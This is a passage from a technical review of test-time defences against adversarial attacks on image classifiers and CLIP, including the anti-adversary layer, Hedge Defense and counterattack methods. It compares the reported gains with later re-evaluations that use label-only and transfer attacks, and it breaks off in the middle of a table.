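The layer changes the score on either side of the boundary but does not move the boundary itself. Without the layer, the score falls smoothly through zero as an attacker moves the input across the boundary. With the layer, it falls to 0.525 and then jumps to −0.525, so an attacker who follows the score can no longer see it approach zero.

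On a real network, the scores can also change too little for an attacker to follow. Suppose the layer raises the gap between the top two logits to 20 and the other classes are negligible. The predicted class's probability is then within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. If the attacker's next query lowers the gap by 0.1, the probability changes by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the attacker sees a probability of exactly 1 both times.

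### The query-count theorem

Alfarra and colleagues support the layer with a theorem about SimBA, an attack that uses only the model's output scores. SimBA picks a feature at random, tries raising and lowering it by a small step ε, and keeps whichever change increases the loss. The theorem compares how many queries SimBA needs with and without the layer.

Let the layer's step be (1 − c)ε. If c is 0.5, for example, the layer moves half as far as the attacker. For c between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

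queries with the layer / queries without it = (ρ/n − Mε/2) / [ c × (ρ/n − cMε/2) ]

Here n is the number of features, M limits how quickly the loss's gradient can change, and ρ is how small the gradient must be for the attack to count as finished. With c = 0.5, the ratio lies between 1.33 and 2, depending on the attacker's step size. By the theorem, SimBA never succeeds if the layer's step is at least as large as the attacker's.

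The result depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth and has an upper limit.
- The attacker's step is smaller than ρ/(nM), but the total change has no limit.
- If a small step in one direction raises the loss, the opposite step lowers it.
- The classifier labels the input correctly.
- The layer takes one step, along the same feature that the attacker has just picked.

The last assumption does not hold for the layer used in the experiments, which changes every pixel at once. Assuming that the label is correct also excludes the case in which the layer does harm.

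A bigger problem is that the proof adds the layer's step to the attacker's image after every round, so each defensive step cancels some of the attacker's progress. In practice, the layer discards its change after answering a query, and the attacker continues from their own copy of the image.

In the linear example, suppose the attacker lowers feature a by 0.01 at a time, and the layer moves a by 0.01 towards the predicted class before each classification. Each attack step lowers the static model's score by 0.02, from 0.4 to −0.02 after 21 steps. The label then changes with or without the layer, although the theorem implies that the attack never succeeds because the two steps are equal. Before the label changes, the layer only adds a constant 0.02 to the scores that the attacker sees, so it doesn't hide which changes to the input help the attack.

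The ratio also compares two upper bounds on the number of queries needed. Each query count in the theorem is enough for the attack to reach a small gradient, but the attack may need far fewer, so a larger bound does not prove that a real attack takes longer. Reaching a small gradient does not guarantee a wrong label either.

### The reported gains

Alfarra and colleagues first tested the layer on classifiers trained without adversarial training. They used two attacks, NES and Bandits, that estimate gradients from the classifier's scores. NES makes many small random changes to an image and averages them, weighting each by its effect on the loss. Bandits works similarly but needs fewer queries because it reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. The table shows accuracy with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The comparison defence adds a little random noise to each input.

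| Data and attack | Static model | With random noise | With the anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 93.7% | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Bandits | 17.2% | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 4.8% | 25.5% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 79.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet, Bandits | 58.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, NES | 21.0% | 60.2% | 66.0% |

These tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 ImageNet images and a smaller step of 0.01. Against NES on CIFAR-10, the layer raised accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7%, far more than random noise did. Against Bandits, the layer did little better than random noise, which needs no gradients.

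The Bandits attack was slightly less effective against the layer when it had more queries. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy under attack was 85.5% with 5,000 queries and 86.4% with 10,000. A working attack should do at least as well with more queries, so the scores probably contained little information it could use.

The layer also appeared to help adversarially trained models, even when the attacker had full access. With K = 2 and α = 0.15, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points on five CIFAR-10 models, and by 10.4 and 11.7 points on two models for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The strongest CIFAR-10 model was trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 60.53% to 79.21%.

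Stronger pushes produced larger gains. On the AWP model, a single step of 10/255 gave 68.57%, a single step of 0.15 gave 74.47%, and two steps of 0.15 gave 79.21%. Alfarra and colleagues took this as evidence that a better optimiser makes the classifier more robust. But a stronger push also makes the scores less informative to the attack, so the same pattern would appear if the layer only hid the boundary.

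Accuracy on clean images barely changed, with the largest fall on CIFAR-100, from 59.37% to 58.42%. It would not change at all if the layer always strengthened the current prediction, but a large step on a curved function can overshoot into another class. Croce and colleagues also saw labels change, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracy. The changes were rare and disappeared with a smaller step.

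### Re-evaluation with labels and transferred attacks

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated the layer as one of nine test-time defences, using the published code and an AWP model for CIFAR-10. If the defended classifier has the same boundary as the static model, an attack that doesn't use the defended scores should succeed equally often against both. They tried two such attacks with the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255.

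One was RayS, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest and sees only the predicted label. It had 10,000 queries per image and needed no knowledge of the model. The other was a transfer attack, in which they ran an improved version of PGD on the static model and gave the resulting images to the defended one. The table compares their results with those of Alfarra and colleagues for an AWP model:

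| Attack | What the attack uses | Static model | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (Alfarra and colleagues) | Gradients and scores | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| Square (Alfarra and colleagues) | Scores | 66.2% | 80.7% |
| RayS (Croce and colleagues) | Labels | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Transferred PGD (Croce and colleagues) | The static model's gradients | 63.7% | 63.7% |

An attack that used only predicted labels was far more effective against the layer than AutoAttack, which had full access to the model. This is the usual sign that scores and gradients are misleading. The 18.7-point gain reflected AutoAttack's difficulty in finding adversarial examples rather than a shortage of them.

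Neither 66.6% nor 63.7% is the defended model's true robust accuracy. The static model's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 60.53%, and if the two models have the same decision boundary, most of the AutoAttack images that fool the static model should also fool the defended one. A defender who wants a single worst-case figure should therefore use the static model's.

Alfarra and colleagues had tested the layer themselves with label-only attacks, which gave little sign of a problem. On 100 images, accuracy under the Boundary Attack was 86% with and without the layer. Under another label-only attack, it was 85% without the layer and 86% with it. Croce and colleagues pointed out that these results were close to the clean accuracy of 88%, so the attacks had hardly worked on either model. They suspected that the attacks were set up incorrectly or run for too few iterations.

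Alfarra and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack on the static model carries over to the defended one. They concluded that the static model's robust accuracy is a lower limit for the defended model's. But if every image that fools the static model also fools the defended one, the static model's robust accuracy is an upper limit. For it to be a lower limit too, the layer must never create new errors. If both conditions hold, the two accuracies are equal, as Croce and colleagues measured.

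### Attackers who see only scores

Alfarra and colleagues had argued from the start that worst-case tests are the least realistic. Companies that offer classifiers online tend to keep their models' details private, so an outside attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. They wrote that if two models do equally well in the worst case, a defender should prefer the one that better resists such attackers.

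Other researchers also treat defence against score-only attacks as a goal in its own right. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that these attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. They add that many services have to return confidence scores because users need to know when a prediction is doubtful.

This argument supports part of the case for the layer. The layer does protect against NES, Bandits and Square when the attacker relies on the scores, cannot obtain the static model or a good substitute, and does not switch to a label-only attack. But RayS, a label-only attack, also only needs to query the model, and the layer had no effect on it. RayS used 10,000 queries, the same number that NES had in the original tests. A defender who builds on publicly available weights also gives attackers everything they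 need for a transfer attack.

The argument doesn't support the paper's claim that its AutoAttack results are improvements against an attacker with full access. It also doesn't show that a defender needs to change the input. If attackers depend on the scores, the defender can alter those directly, without any backward passes through the network. The layer has no scores to hide when the service returns only labels.

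Chen and colleagues took this direct approach and acknowledged that it does not improve worst-case robustness. Their defence leaves the prediction unchanged but adjusts the logits so that the margin appears to move in the opposite direction. In one version, a true margin m between 0 and 6 is reported as 6 − m. As an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 1, the reported margin rises from 1 to 5, so the attacker abandons a direction that was working. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 80.59% after 2,500 queries from the Square attack, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training, the best earlier defence.

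If a defence always moves the reported margin the wrong way, attackers can learn this and reverse direction. Chen and colleagues also designed a wavy version of the defence, in which the reported margin is reversed only over some ranges. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, overcame this version with an attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it gets stuck, which improved the attack success rate by more than 35%.

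Their own defence multiplies all the logits by a random number for each query, which changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. They state that it does not work against label-only attacks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object that attackers can average out such randomness by making more queries. They return to a fixed rule. It chooses probabilities whose apparent gradient points away from the true one, while keeping the top class and limiting their total change.

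These defences differ in how many extra queries a score-based attacker needs, but none of them moves the decision boundary. The anti-adversary layer has a further drawback for honest users, because it makes the classifier more confident even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the logits towards accurate confidence levels while misleading the attacker.

### What a better label would be worth

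Yeh, Yu and Lu (2024), in *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, measured how well the same kind of push works when it follows the true label. They moved CIFAR-10 training images away from the boundary and gave them to an ordinary classifier, with and without an attack:

| Steps away from the boundary | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
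| Accuracy without an attack | 95.16% | 89.94% | 98.56% | 99.63% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.18% | 6.18% | 83.64% | 96.78% | 100% |

A defender could not achieve these results on new images, because the procedure uses each image's correct label. Accuracy reaches 100% even on clean images, since the steps also correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues avoided needing the label at test time by training a separate network, called a purifier. It learns to turn an attacked image into a version of the original that has been moved away from the decision boundary. Unlike the anti-adversary layer, a purifier does not have to follow the classifier's prediction, so it can in principle bring an image back across the boundary.

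The gains were smaller and did not keep growing with the number of steps. Against PGD attacks that ignored the purifier, training it to aim one step beyond the original image raised robust accuracy from 73.13% to 86.10%, but aiming seven steps beyond lowered it to 56.21%. A test on another classifier used BPDA, which lets an attacker approximate gradients through the purifier. Robust accuracy in that test was 47.37% when the purifier aimed for the original image and peaked at 59.94% when it aimed three steps beyond. Yeh and colleagues suggest that much of the difference from the first experiment comes from the missing true label and the difficulty of learning such large moves.

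A defence can also get the label from a more reliable source than a single run of the static model. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) masks the internal units of a network that matter little to the predicted class. If a transfer attack made that prediction wrong before the masking began, the defence would not help, so Kulkarni and Weng choose the class by averaging the logits over several noisy copies of the input. They report an average gain of 1.5 percentage points under attacks designed for their defence.

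The anti-adversary layer could use the same averaged label, and could then push an attacked input back towards the correct class. But a defender with a more reliable label could return that label without changing the image.

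## Defences that weaken the model's current prediction

The anti-adversary layer cannot correct a wrong prediction because it moves the input toward the class the model already predicts. A defender can instead push the input away from that class. If an attacker has only just moved an image across the decision boundary, a small push may bring it back. The same push can drive a correctly classified image into a wrong class, and the defender does not know whether a given image is misclassified.

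Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) began *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* by observing that random noise undoes some attacks. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, noise cut DeepFool's success rate from 41.85% to 34.52% and the Square attack's from 40.55% to 32.21%. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square stops at its first success, so both tend to leave images very close to the decision boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and noise lowered its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

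### Attacking every class at once

Hedge Defense replaces the random noise with a calculated change. Within a budget, it looks for the change δ that maximises

Σ L(x + δ, c), summed over all classes c

where L is the cross-entropy loss for class c. The defender does not need to know the true label, because the procedure attacks every class.

Wu and colleagues start from a random point within 8/255 of the input, take 20 PGD steps of 4/255 and classify the result. This takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes, and Croce and colleagues measured a 46-fold increase in running time.

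Attacking every class sounds as if it should flatten the probabilities, but it does the opposite. With C classes, the derivative of the summed loss with respect to class k's logit is

C × pₖ − 1

The derivative is positive for any class with a probability above 1/C, so the defence tries to raise the logits of the more likely classes and lower the rest. Suppose one of ten classes has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.45 and the other eight share the remaining 0.05 equally. The derivatives are 4 and 3.5 for the two leading classes and about −0.94 for each of the others.

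Wu and colleagues also show that their objective amounts to moving the model's output away from a uniform distribution. When they reversed the procedure to move the output towards uniform, the resulting attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.78% to 21.06%.

Hedge Defense weakens the current prediction only relative to the runner-up, and only when the runner-up's logit rises faster. This cannot happen with two classes. The derivatives are 2p − 1 for the predicted class and 1 − 2p for the other, so small steps always widen the margin, as they do in the anti-adversary layer. In the three-feature example, once an attack had pushed the score below zero, Hedge Defense would push it lower still, unless its random start crossed the boundary.

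### The argument from steeper gradients

Wu and colleagues argue that the defence works because adversarial training stabilises the true class's output around each image but not the outputs of the wrong classes. If an attacked image is misclassified, the predicted class should therefore have steeper gradients than the true one, and its output should fall first when the defence attacks all the classes.

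They illustrate this with a theoretical model with two classes and one feature. The true boundary is at 0, but the classifier has learned one that is slightly too high, say at 0.04. An attacker moves a positive input from 0.12 to 0.02, and the classifier calls it negative. Suppose that, for inputs above 0, the positive class's score rises by 1 per unit and the negative class's falls by 5, so the sum of the scores falls by 4 per unit. A defence that lowers this sum must raise the feature, and a step of 0.1 takes the input back to 0.12.

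This model lowers raw scores, whereas the algorithm raises cross-entropy losses. The difference matters because the two-class result above applies to the cross-entropy loss, and the same step would then move the input from 0.02 to −0.08, deeper into the wrong class. The model's assumptions also include much of what it is meant to show, because its slopes change at the true boundary rather than the learned one and so reveal the correct class even where the classifier is wrong.

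Wu and colleagues estimated the steepness of the true and wrong classes on the TRADES network. The wrong class was generally steeper on images whose predictions Hedge Defense corrected, and the true class was generally steeper on images it caused the network to misclassify. Steepness is evidently related to outcome, but the comparison sorts images by outcome, so it does not show how often the wrong class is steeper across all attacked images.

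In another test, they ran PGD on 8,492 correctly classified images and then attacked whatever label the network gave the results:

| Result of the first attack | Images | Changed class under the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network fooled | 2,908 | 2,889 (99%) |
| Network still correct | 5,584 | 2,551 (46%) |

Wu and colleagues read the gap as evidence that wrong classes are easier to attack, but it would probably be large even if the wrong classes were no steeper than the true ones. Each fooled image has a correctly classified original within the attack budget, so there is certain to be a change that flips its label. The same kind of attack had just failed on the images in the other row.

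### One image restored and another lost

Hedge Defense can both help and harm, even in a classifier with one feature and three classes. Let the logits be 8x − 2 for class A, 4x for class B and 0 for class C. Classes A and B tie at x = 0.5, and A has the higher logit above that point. The attacker and the defender may each move x by up to 0.08.

| | x | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
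| Image of A | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.20 | A |
| The same image after an attack | 0.47 | 1.76 | 1.88 | B |
| After Hedge Defense | 0.55 | 2.40 | 2.20 | A |
| Unaltered image of B | 0.45 | 1.60 | 1.80 | B |
| After Hedge Defense | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.12 | A |

At x = 0.47, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.435, 0.490 and 0.075. The derivatives of the summed loss with respect to their logits are 0.30, 0.47 and −0.78, so its slope in x is 0.30 × 8 + 0.47 × 4, or about 4.3. The defence raises x, which makes C less likely and moves A ahead of B. This returns the attacked image to its correct class, but the same increase in x causes the unaltered image of B to be misclassified.

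The steeper-gradient argument does not explain this success. The slopes of the three losses at x = 0.47 are −2.6 for A, 1.4 for B and 5.4 for C, so the wrong class, B, has the shallowest loss. Class C dominates the sum because cross-entropy is steepest for unlikely classes.

In this example, the defence only moves the boundary between A and B from 0.5 to 0.42, which makes images of A harder to attack and images of B easier. An attacker could raise an image of B from 0.35 to 0.43, where the static model still classifies it correctly, and Hedge Defense would then raise it to 0.51, where the model misclassifies it as A.

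### The reported gains

Wu and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained networks against nine attacks, all computed on the static model. The defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66% on the strongest CIFAR-10 network, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 33.18% to 38.54% on an ImageNet network.

The table gives their results for a smaller CIFAR-10 network, which Croce and colleagues later retested. In the last row, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under each of the nine attacks.

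| Attack | Static model | With random noise | With Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.48% | 89.21% | 89.16% |
| PGD | 66.59% | 66.58% | 69.04% |
| Square | 69.07% | 75.30% | 81.11% |
| RayS | 69.30% | 77.12% | 79.99% |
| AutoAttack | 63.24% | 64.80% | 70.07% |
| Worst of the nine | 63.22% | 63.08% | 65.70% |

The largest gains are against Square and RayS, which stop as soon as they succeed. Random noise alone produces much of these gains. Against the combined attacks, the gain falls to about 2.5 points.

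Hedge Defense depends on the network already being robust. On a network without adversarial training, accuracy with the defence was still 0% under PGD and only 1.25% under AutoAttack.

Wu and colleagues also attacked Hedge Defense directly. At each step, they ran the defence on the attacker's image, computed the gradient at the resulting image and applied that gradient to the attacker's image. On one network, accuracy under ordinary PGD was 63.17% without the defence and 66.38% with it. The new attack lowered the defended model's accuracy only to 65.78%, and they concluded that the defence had withstood the attack. However, their attack did not average over the defence's random starting points.

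### The re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of Hedge Defense, since no official code was available. Their adaptive attack ran the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack against a cheaper five-step version of the defence, using BPDA to approximate gradients and EoT to average over four random starts. They aimed at five wrong classes in turn and tested the resulting images on the full 20-step defence. They also transferred attacks from the static model. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with each network named after the researchers who trained it:

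| Network | Static model | Defended, transfer attack | Defended, adaptive attack | Defended, worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and others | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and others | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

Against the transfer attack alone, Hedge Defense adds between 2.9 and 9.1 points. In the worst case, it adds 0.2 points (two images in 1,000) on one network, makes no difference on a second and loses 2 points on the third. On the second network, it had still added 2.6 points under Wu and colleagues' own adaptive attack.

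Part of the original gain arose because AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when an attack fails or the model was already wrong. On a network that withstands 63% of attacks, most images in a transfer test are therefore unaltered, and the test counts correct classifications of these clean images as robustness. Croce and colleagues measured 69.2% accuracy with this default and 65.9% when they passed on the altered images with the highest loss instead. (Their appendix is inconsistent about the network's size, but the figures match the first row of the table.) Unaltered images thus account for more than half of the apparent 6.2-point gain over the static model.

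An attack that fails on the static model can still bring an image close to the boundary, where Hedge Defense may push it across, as with the image of B at 0.43. Replacing the images from failed attacks with clean ones removes these cases, where the defence does harm.

### Attacking only the predicted class

A more direct approach is to attack only the predicted label, as several methods for ordinary classifiers do. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) nonetheless names Hedge Defense as the closest forerunner of its own method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

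Wu and colleagues found that attacking the model's predictions corrected 1,928 of the 2,908 fooled images, but it also caused the model to misclassify 2,551 of the 5,584 attacked images that were still classified correctly. Applying this defence to every attacked image would therefore reduce the number of correct predictions from 5,584 to 4,961.

Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, deal with this by training a network that resists the defender's own push. They train it on fast gradient sign attacks until it withstands these almost perfectly but fails against nearly everything else. At test time, they take one fast gradient sign step of 8/255 away from the predicted class. A correct prediction should survive, because the network has learned to resist exactly this step, while a prediction that another attack has produced should give way. Their results on CIFAR-10 were:

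| | No attack | Fast gradient sign attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defensive step | 86.33% | 94.41% | 0.18% |
| With the defensive step | 86.25% | 61.41% | 79.06% |

The defence hardly changes accuracy on clean images, but the middle column shows that it makes accuracy on attacked images much lower. The network classified most of those images correctly until the defensive step pushed them further in the attacker's direction, for a total change of 16/255 that the network had not learned to resist. A single-step attack with a budget of 8/255 already lowers accuracy to 61.41%, so robust accuracy at that budget cannot be higher, although Tang and Zhang describe the method as effective against adaptive attacks.

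The loss of accuracy on clean images can also be much larger. In a test on ImageNet, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found that this defence cut an attack's success rate from 70.6% to 0.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 32.4%. With so many clean images misclassified, the low success rate probably means that attacked images left the attacker's target class, not that most returned to the correct one.

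In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) first weaken the model's prediction and then strengthen whatever replaces it. They raise the entropy of the output, which pulls the probabilities towards uniform, and then lower it. A loss from a separate self-supervised task, such as reconstructing the image, also guides both stages. They use this approach because attacked images often receive confident wrong predictions, whereas Wu and colleagues had argued that attacks usually produce uncertain ones. The confidence depends on the attack, since Ma and colleagues found that attacks that raised the loss further also produced more confident predictions. An attacker can therefore influence the signal that their method uses to set the strength of its corrections.

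*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses a separate detector to select which images to correct. When the detector flags an image, the method attacks the image's current label until the label changes, then returns the new label. This restored the original class in 91% to 100% of cases across seven standard attacks and three image datasets. The test included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so these figures exclude the detector's mistakes. If the detector flags a correctly classified clean image, the method always returns a wrong label.

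The seven attacks targeted only the classifier, and most of them leave an image close to the boundary with its original class. An attacker who knows about the correction could look for a point in the wrong class whose nearest boundary is with a third class. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that correction is harder when an image lies far from its original class or when other classes also have high scores.

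## Counterattacks that protect CLIP image classifiers

Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer both use a classifier's class scores to choose which direction to move an image. A defence can also ignore classes and push the image away from the network's internal description of it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed this for the image-and-text model CLIP in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (March 2025), calling it a test-time counterattack. Four later defences have much higher reported accuracy under standard attacks, but attackers who know about the original counterattack defeat it almost completely.

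### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder f turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder g turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. CLIP's developers trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption have embeddings that point in similar directions.

To classify an image, the user writes one phrase for each class, usually "a photo of" followed by the class name. CLIP picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the image:

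similarity = f(x) · g(phrase) / ( ‖f(x)‖ × ‖g(phrase)‖ )

The user can therefore change the list of classes without retraining. To get probabilities, CLIP divides the similarities by a temperature, typically 0.01, and applies softmax. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat". The logits are then 27 and 25, and the probability of "dog" is 88%. Only the direction of the embedding affects the similarities, so doubling all its numbers leaves them unchanged.

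CLIP is very easy to attack. A 10-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255 cut its average accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.51% to 2.70%.

### The counterattack step by step

The counterattack looks for a small change δ that moves the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖, with no pixel value changing by more than 4/255

The gradient of this distance with respect to the pixels is a saliency map for the whole embedding instead of for one class. Xing and colleagues use it as follows:

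1. Add random noise δ₀ of up to 4/255 to each pixel value.
2. Measure the drift, τ = ‖f(x + δ₀) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
3. If τ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
4. Otherwise, start from the noise and take N PGD steps that increase the distance from f(x).
5. Average the noise and the results of all N steps, add this average to the image and classify it.

The noise also gives the search a starting direction. Without it, the distance starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient provides no direction.

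The average in the last step weights the change after step j in proportion to exp(2j). With N = 2, the weights are about 0.02 for the noise, 0.12 for the first step and 0.87 for the second.

The objective does not direct the image towards the correct class. The method assumes that an attacked image sits in a small region with the wrong label, and that moving it far enough in embedding space will usually take it out of that region. Some of this movement may also have no effect on the prediction. For example, doubling the embedding's length without changing its direction would move it by a distance equal to its original length, but the prediction would stay the same.

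The threshold in step 3 protects clean images, which usually drift more than attacked ones under this noise. Raising it means counterattacking more images of both kinds:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.46% | 18.14% |
| 0.2 | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| 0.3 | 54.18% | 43.89% |
| 0.4 | 47.75% | 44.52% |

### Results when the attacker does not know about the defence

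Xing and colleagues gave the attacker full access to CLIP's weights but no knowledge of the counterattack. Their figures therefore describe a transfer attack from the static model to the defended one. The table gives averages over 16 datasets under 10-step PGD:

| | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 2.70% | 61.51% | 0.09% | 61.51% |
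| Random noise | 3.86% | 61.61% | 0.06% | 61.61% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 12.01% | 57.35% | 0.53% | 57.32% |
| Hedge Defense | 13.81% | 56.62% | 1.19% | 56.62% |
| Combining nine flipped and cropped copies | 33.28% | 61.79% | 7.79% | 61.79% |
| Best adversarially trained CLIP | 28.76% | 42.30% | 10.70% | 37.58% |
| Counterattack | 39.17% | 59.75% | 20.63% | 55.99% |

At the smaller budget, the counterattack beats the nine copies by only about six points, and the copies require no gradients and do not reduce clean accuracy. But the copies' results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about four points.

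The counterattack used two steps against the weaker attack and five against the stronger one, but a defender does not know how strong an attack will be. Extra steps also lower accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, it fell from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when the attack is unknown, so a defender who follows this advice should not expect the 20.63% achieved with five.

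One dataset also inflates the averages. PCAM contains microscope images of lymph nodes in two classes, and undefended CLIP classifies 52.02% of them correctly, hardly better than guessing. The attack lowers that to 0.08%, and the counterattack restores it to 52.85%. A defence that guessed at random would do nearly as well, yet this dataset accounts for 3.3 of the 36.5 points gained at the smaller budget.

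The counterattack helps adversarially trained models less. At a budget of 1/255, it raised the accuracy of two such models by 2.5 and 2.1 points, and that of a third, which started lower, by 13.9. Adversarial training makes the embedding far less sensitive to pixel changes, so the counterattack can't move it as far. For the same reason, Xing and colleagues had to measure the drift with the original encoder.

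### Whether attacked images are "falsely stable"

The threshold depends on an observation that Xing and colleagues call false stability. They attacked 100 images from each dataset with PGD and added random noise. The embeddings of attacked images drifted unusually little with noise of 1/255 or 4/255, but their drift rose disproportionately with stronger noise. The drift of clean images rose steadily.

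Xing and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. For small noise n, the drift is approximately ‖Jn‖, where J is the Jacobian of the embedding. PGD follows directions in which the embedding changes quickly, and random noise has only a tiny component in any one direction. They conclude that noise must move an attacked image's embedding less than a clean one's. But noise has an equally tiny component in the steepest direction of a clean image, and an embedding that changes quickly in one direction doesn't necessarily change more slowly in the others.

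Wu and colleagues, who proposed Hedge Defense, had reported the opposite, that small amounts of noise disturb attacked images more than clean ones. The two teams' tests differ in three ways:

- **The attack.** Wu and colleagues saw the clearest effect with DeepFool and Square, which stop close to the decision boundary, not with PGD.
- **The model.** They used networks with adversarial training, while Xing and colleagues used the original CLIP.
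- **The measure.** They counted changes of label, not drift in the embedding. An image beside the boundary can change label after a very small drift.

The results are compatible for PGD, since noise hardly affected it in Wu and colleagues' test and barely helped CLIP against it in the table above. Neither finding holds for attacked images in general, so an attacker who stops at the boundary may produce images that the threshold handles badly.

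False stability also depends on the type of disturbance. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) compared pixel noise with a mixture of slight rotations, shifts, blurring and colour changes on 20 datasets. Under the mixture, the drift increased steadily with the strength of the attack on every dataset, so attacked images were more fragile than clean ones. Under pixel noise, the drift showed no consistent trend. On a set of sketches, for example, it rose as the attack budget went from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255. A fixed threshold on noise drift is therefore an unreliable way to recognise attacks of unknown strength.

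### Adding random directions

Two successors to the counterattack appeared in November 2025. In one of them, *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that plain PGD explores too narrow a range of changes. The counterattack is computed without the true label, so the direction that moves the embedding fastest from its current position may not undo the attack.

At each step, they scale the gradient to length 1, giving g, and draw a random vector r. They remove the part of r that lies along g and scale the rest to length 1, giving r⊥. The step direction is

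d = g + λ × r⊥

They then average d with the directions of earlier steps, which they call momentum, and move each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the result. For example, if g is (0.6, 0.8) and r is (1, 0), then r⊥ is (0.8, −0.6). With λ = 0.05, the best value they found, d is (0.64, 0.77). Its entries have the same signs as those of g, so the random part would not change this step. The random part matters only for pixels whose gradient is close to zero. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, it would reverse the signs of fewer than 2% of them in the first step.

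Their drift measure averages over several noisy copies and uses cosine similarity, which ignores changes in the embedding's length. A smooth weight then mixes the counterattack with plain noise, replacing the all-or-nothing threshold. (Their text describes inputs with low drift as probably clean, but their formula counterattacks exactly those inputs most strongly, as false stability requires.)

With a budget of 4/255, average robust accuracy on the 16 datasets rose from 21.22% with the original counterattack to 31.02%, and clean accuracy rose from 55.63% to 58.26%. At 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 40.08% to 46.04%. The new search directions produced nearly all the gain in robustness, while the new drift measure mainly improved clean accuracy.

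Diversity may not be the whole explanation. Adding the best amount of randomness raised robust accuracy from 27.25% to 31.52%, but increasing the step size from 1/255 to 4/255 raised it slightly more, from 27.43% to 32.39%.

### Correcting the embedding instead of the image

The other defence from November 2025 needs no gradients. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It computes the difference between the original image's embedding and each copy's, then averages these differences to get d̄. Its consistency score is the average cosine similarity between each difference and d̄.

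The copies of a clean image move its embedding in scattered directions. Flipping and rotating an attacked image partly undoes the attack, so its copies tend to move the embedding in the same direction. If the consistency score is above 0.85, the defence replaces the embedding with

f(x) + 7 × d̄

and compares the result with the class phrases as usual. As printed, each difference is f(x) minus the copy's embedding, so the formula moves the image away from its copies. The explanation implies the opposite direction, and anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

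On 13 datasets, the defended model's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 80.94%, compared with 19.74% for the original counterattack and 62.57% for CLIP on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, the defended model classified 65.55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 15.25% of clean images for CLIP.

An attack cannot make a photograph's location easier to recognise. Su and Balogh explain that PGD gives away the answer. It uses the correct label to push the embedding directly away from the correct class, so reversing the push points to that class, even for images that CLIP would have got wrong without an attack. They tested this on six datasets with attacks that reveal more or less about the label:

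| Attack | Robust accuracy with the correction |
|---|---|
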